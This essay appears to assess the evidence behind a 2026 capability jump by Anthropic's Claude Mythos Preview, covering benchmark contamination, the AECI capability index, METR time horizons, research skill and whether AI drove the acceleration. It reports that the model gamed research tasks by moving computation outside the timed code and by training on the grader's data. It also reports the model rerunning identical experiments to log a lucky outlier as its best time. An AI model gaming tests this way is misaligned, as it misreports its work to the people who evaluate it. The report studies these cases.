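Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the official fix and estimate the probability that the patch was memorized. Removing every problem that any compared model appeared to have memorized shrank each of three SWE-bench versions by 8 to 15% and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic acknowledged signs that Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder problems. The check looks for copied code and comments, so it would probably miss a memorized solution that the model had rewritten.

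Faulty problems are a bigger worry on SWE-bench Verified. The gain there is about 66 problems, fewer than the roughly 82 that OpenAI found faulty in its February audit, so in the worst case the faulty problems could account for the whole gain. That is unlikely, since Opus 4.6 must have passed some of them too, but it was a good reason to rely more on other tests. The USAMO, an American mathematics olympiad for school students, took place on 21 and 22 March, after the model's training data ended, so leaked solutions cannot explain that score. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models, but the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. This test's weakness is that it has only six problems.

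Mythos Preview's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 82% to 92.1% when Anthropic used a corrected version of the tasks and extended the time limit to four hours. The higher score is almost 27 points above Opus 4.6's 65.4%, but about ten of those points come from the changed conditions.

The model also found two ways of cheating that Anthropic had not seen before in its research tasks. In one task, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In another, it found the data that the grader used and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic excluded these runs, which would otherwise have counted as evidence of research skill.

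The evidence strongly supported a real improvement in software work, though not the exact number of points.

### The size of the jump

Anthropic introduced its capability index, the AECI, in the same document. The index covered about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Substack essay about the release, gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read off Anthropic's chart.

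The score of 161 is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure a model at this level precisely. A different set of benchmarks could also raise or lower the score, depending on how well they matched the model's strengths. Still, a jump of about eight points in 61 days was far more than the two or three points expected from the earlier trend.

Anthropic then calculated how much faster the index was rising. It drew one line up to a chosen model and a second line from there to Mythos Preview, then divided the second slope by the first. With the lines meeting at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the lines meeting at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

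The higher ratio depends almost entirely on one model, because Mythos Preview is the only one after the break. Epoch AI's study of acceleration used a statistical criterion to decide whether a trend had a break at all, and the criterion penalizes each additional break. Anthropic instead tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Its results justify saying that Mythos Preview was well above the trend, but not that progress had become four times as fast, because a single high point could be either a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend.

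### How far the gain extended

Scores rose on every benchmark in the table and on tests of reading charts and searching very long inputs, so the gain was not limited to one kind of task. It was uneven, however, with the odds of success rising 3.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified and 3.1-fold on SWE-bench Pro, but only 1.5-fold on OSWorld. Biology experts found Mythos Preview very good at combining published findings but weaker when a problem needed a novel approach.

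Mythos Preview led the best rival model by 20 points on SWE-bench Pro, but by only 2.4 on the USAMO and 0.2 on GPQA Diamond. Much of Anthropic's 55-point gain on the USAMO's mathematical proofs therefore brought it level with OpenAI, and counting all 55 points would overestimate the progress of AI as a whole.

The gain was clearest in cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 exploited flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a formal version of the task, although the test left out some of the browser's defenses. Nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, but it still beat its predecessors when Anthropic removed them, so its advantage did not depend on those two flaws alone.

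### A time horizon at the limit of METR's tasks

On 8 May, METR added an early version of the model to its chart of time horizons. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, the most its tasks could measure reliably, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found to be close to the existing trend. If horizons doubled every 131 days, as METR had estimated in January, 12 hours would become 16.6 hours after 61 days, so 16 hours is about what the old trend predicted. But the top of the interval, 55 hours, would require a doubling every 28 days, and the bottom is below Opus 4.6's horizon, so the measurement is compatible with rapid acceleration, steady progress or no progress.

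The result was decent evidence that the model could often complete self-contained software tasks of a working day or more, but almost none about the pace of progress. On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026) had predicted 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* by comparing earlier models' aggregate scores with their horizons. METR's number matched this forecast but could not confirm it, because it was a minimum.

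The statistical method added to the uncertainty. METR (2026) had explained in March that many reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower recent 50% horizons and often raise 80% horizons.

### Research ability and judgment

An outside group tested an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, build and test those four. This was the best public evidence of a gain in research ability, because the answers could not have been in the training data. But the test covered only one task, with a clear goal and quick feedback. The model missed the fifth insight partly because it misjudged the quality of its own ideas and tested its hypotheses too little.

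Anthropic's staff saw similar weaknesses. After one attempt to speed up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although it had noted that the typical time was about 7.58. This would count as progress under a scoring rule that keeps the best time.

In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Its reported weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks and understanding the organization's priorities. The sample is small, but these complaints agree with the outside test. Together they supported the conclusion that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at carrying out research, but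 that its judgment still needed supervision.

### Eight months of progress in two

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gets its title by multiplying the two months between the releases by the slope ratio of 4.28, which gives about 8.6 months. The chart shows a smaller gain. The index rose eight points in those 61 days, while the fitted slope of 67.4 points a year implies a rise of 11. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, eight points are about six months of progress. That is still remarkable, but the other two and a half months come from the fitted line.

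The two months between the release dates are also a poor basis for calculating the speed of research. Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, 19 days after it released Opus 4.6. A company can finish two models at almost the same time and announce them months apart, or the reverse.

The essay then applies the speed-up to time horizons. It divides a doubling time of three months by about 3, a ratio near the middle of Anthropic's range, to get one month. It converts the jump in the index into 2.86 doublings, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 87. Seven more monthly doublings would raise it to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time human work.

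The author called this scenario unlikely and thought the jump was probably an outlier, though the title does not convey this. The calculation assumes that the AECI still predicts time horizons at a level where both measures had too few hard tasks, and that a jump between two models will repeat every two months. METR later published an interval with an upper end of 55 hours. This was only weak evidence against 87 hours, because METR considered its measurements unreliable in that range.

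A better test came within days, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic fitted a line through its leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about one point above that line, within the error bars. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend.

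If Anthropic had found a faster way to improve all its models, Opus 4.7 would probably have been well above the line too. An explanation specific to Mythos Preview fits better. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributes Mythos Preview's position above the line to its size, and leaked information had described it as part of a new, larger class of models.

This was moderately strong evidence that the jump was not the start of a new trend, but it did not show that the jump was an illusion. It also could not show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research, because Opus 4.7 appeared only nine days after Mythos Preview, the stronger model, which had little time to contribute to it.

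### Whether AI had caused the jump

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerned acceleration caused by AI, so the company also had to explain the jump. It gave four reasons why AI had not doubled the pace:

1. Interviews with the staff involved traced the identifiable gains to human research.
2. The jump reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it could not measure that model's own contribution.
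3. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, because experiments also need computing power.
4. Early claims that the model had made major discoveries shrank when Anthropic investigated them.

Anthropic considered the first reason the most direct, but outsiders could not check it because the details were confidential. The second reason is correct, but it means that the index could not be used to clear Mythos Preview either.

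The third depends on an uncertain conversion from productivity to progress. Anthropic thought that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain reported. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the same gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.75. By his estimate, a productivity gain of less than sixfold would double the rate of progress. The fourfold figure came from an informal, voluntary poll.

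Anthropic relied mainly on its daily experience that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, and said it was less confident than for any earlier model. In May, METR criticized the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. Anthropic did consider that possibility for Mythos Preview but called it unlikely by default. The public evidence in April made an AI-driven doubling look improbable but did not rule it out.

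### Later evidence

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of building exploits, and found that Mythos Preview had been a major advance in cybersecurity. The model's coding scores look less reliable, because OpenAI's July counts imply that it passed at least 38 broken SWE-bench Pro tasks.

The next models did not repeat the jump. Anthropic (2026) reported on 28 May that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview. In June METR (2026) tested the successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The new model solved some that no public model had solved before, but METR judged the improvement to be roughly in line with the trend. In an open-ended research task, the model also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, much as its predecessor had.

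If the horizon had doubled every month from 87 hours, it would have reached about 2,800 hours by September. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra that month was about 40 hours, and in November Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

The milder claim, that progress had accelerated, held up better. The rate in METR's November assessment, 29 points a year, was almost the same as the 28.8 that Anthropic had calculated in April using the earlier break. Even on dprkay's reading, which includes a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was steeper than the earlier one, so forecasters who concluded from Opus 4.7 that progress had returned to its old pace were also wrong. METR attributed most of the later acceleration to AI. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of how it built Mythos Preview, because researchers could use that model only after it existed.

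| Step | Evidence by the end of spring 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Well-specified tasks in software, mathematics and science | Valid for such work; weak for research choices |
| Reality | Lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points after memorization checks | Real; exact size uncertain |
| Size | AECI about 153 to 161; slope ratio 1.86 to 4.3 | Large jump; new pace unknown |
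| Generality | Gains on all main benchmarks, largest lead over rivals in software | Broad but uneven |
| Autonomy | Horizon of at least 16 hours, interval 8.5 to 55 | Long software tasks; no evidence of faster growth |
| Research ability | Four of five insights found, but poor judgment of ideas | Better at carrying out research; supervision needed |
| Future pace | One high point, then Opus 4.7 near the old line | One-month doubling unsupported; later evidence showed a milder acceleration |
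| AI as the cause | Confidential interviews and a fourfold productivity estimate | AI-driven doubling improbable, not excluded |
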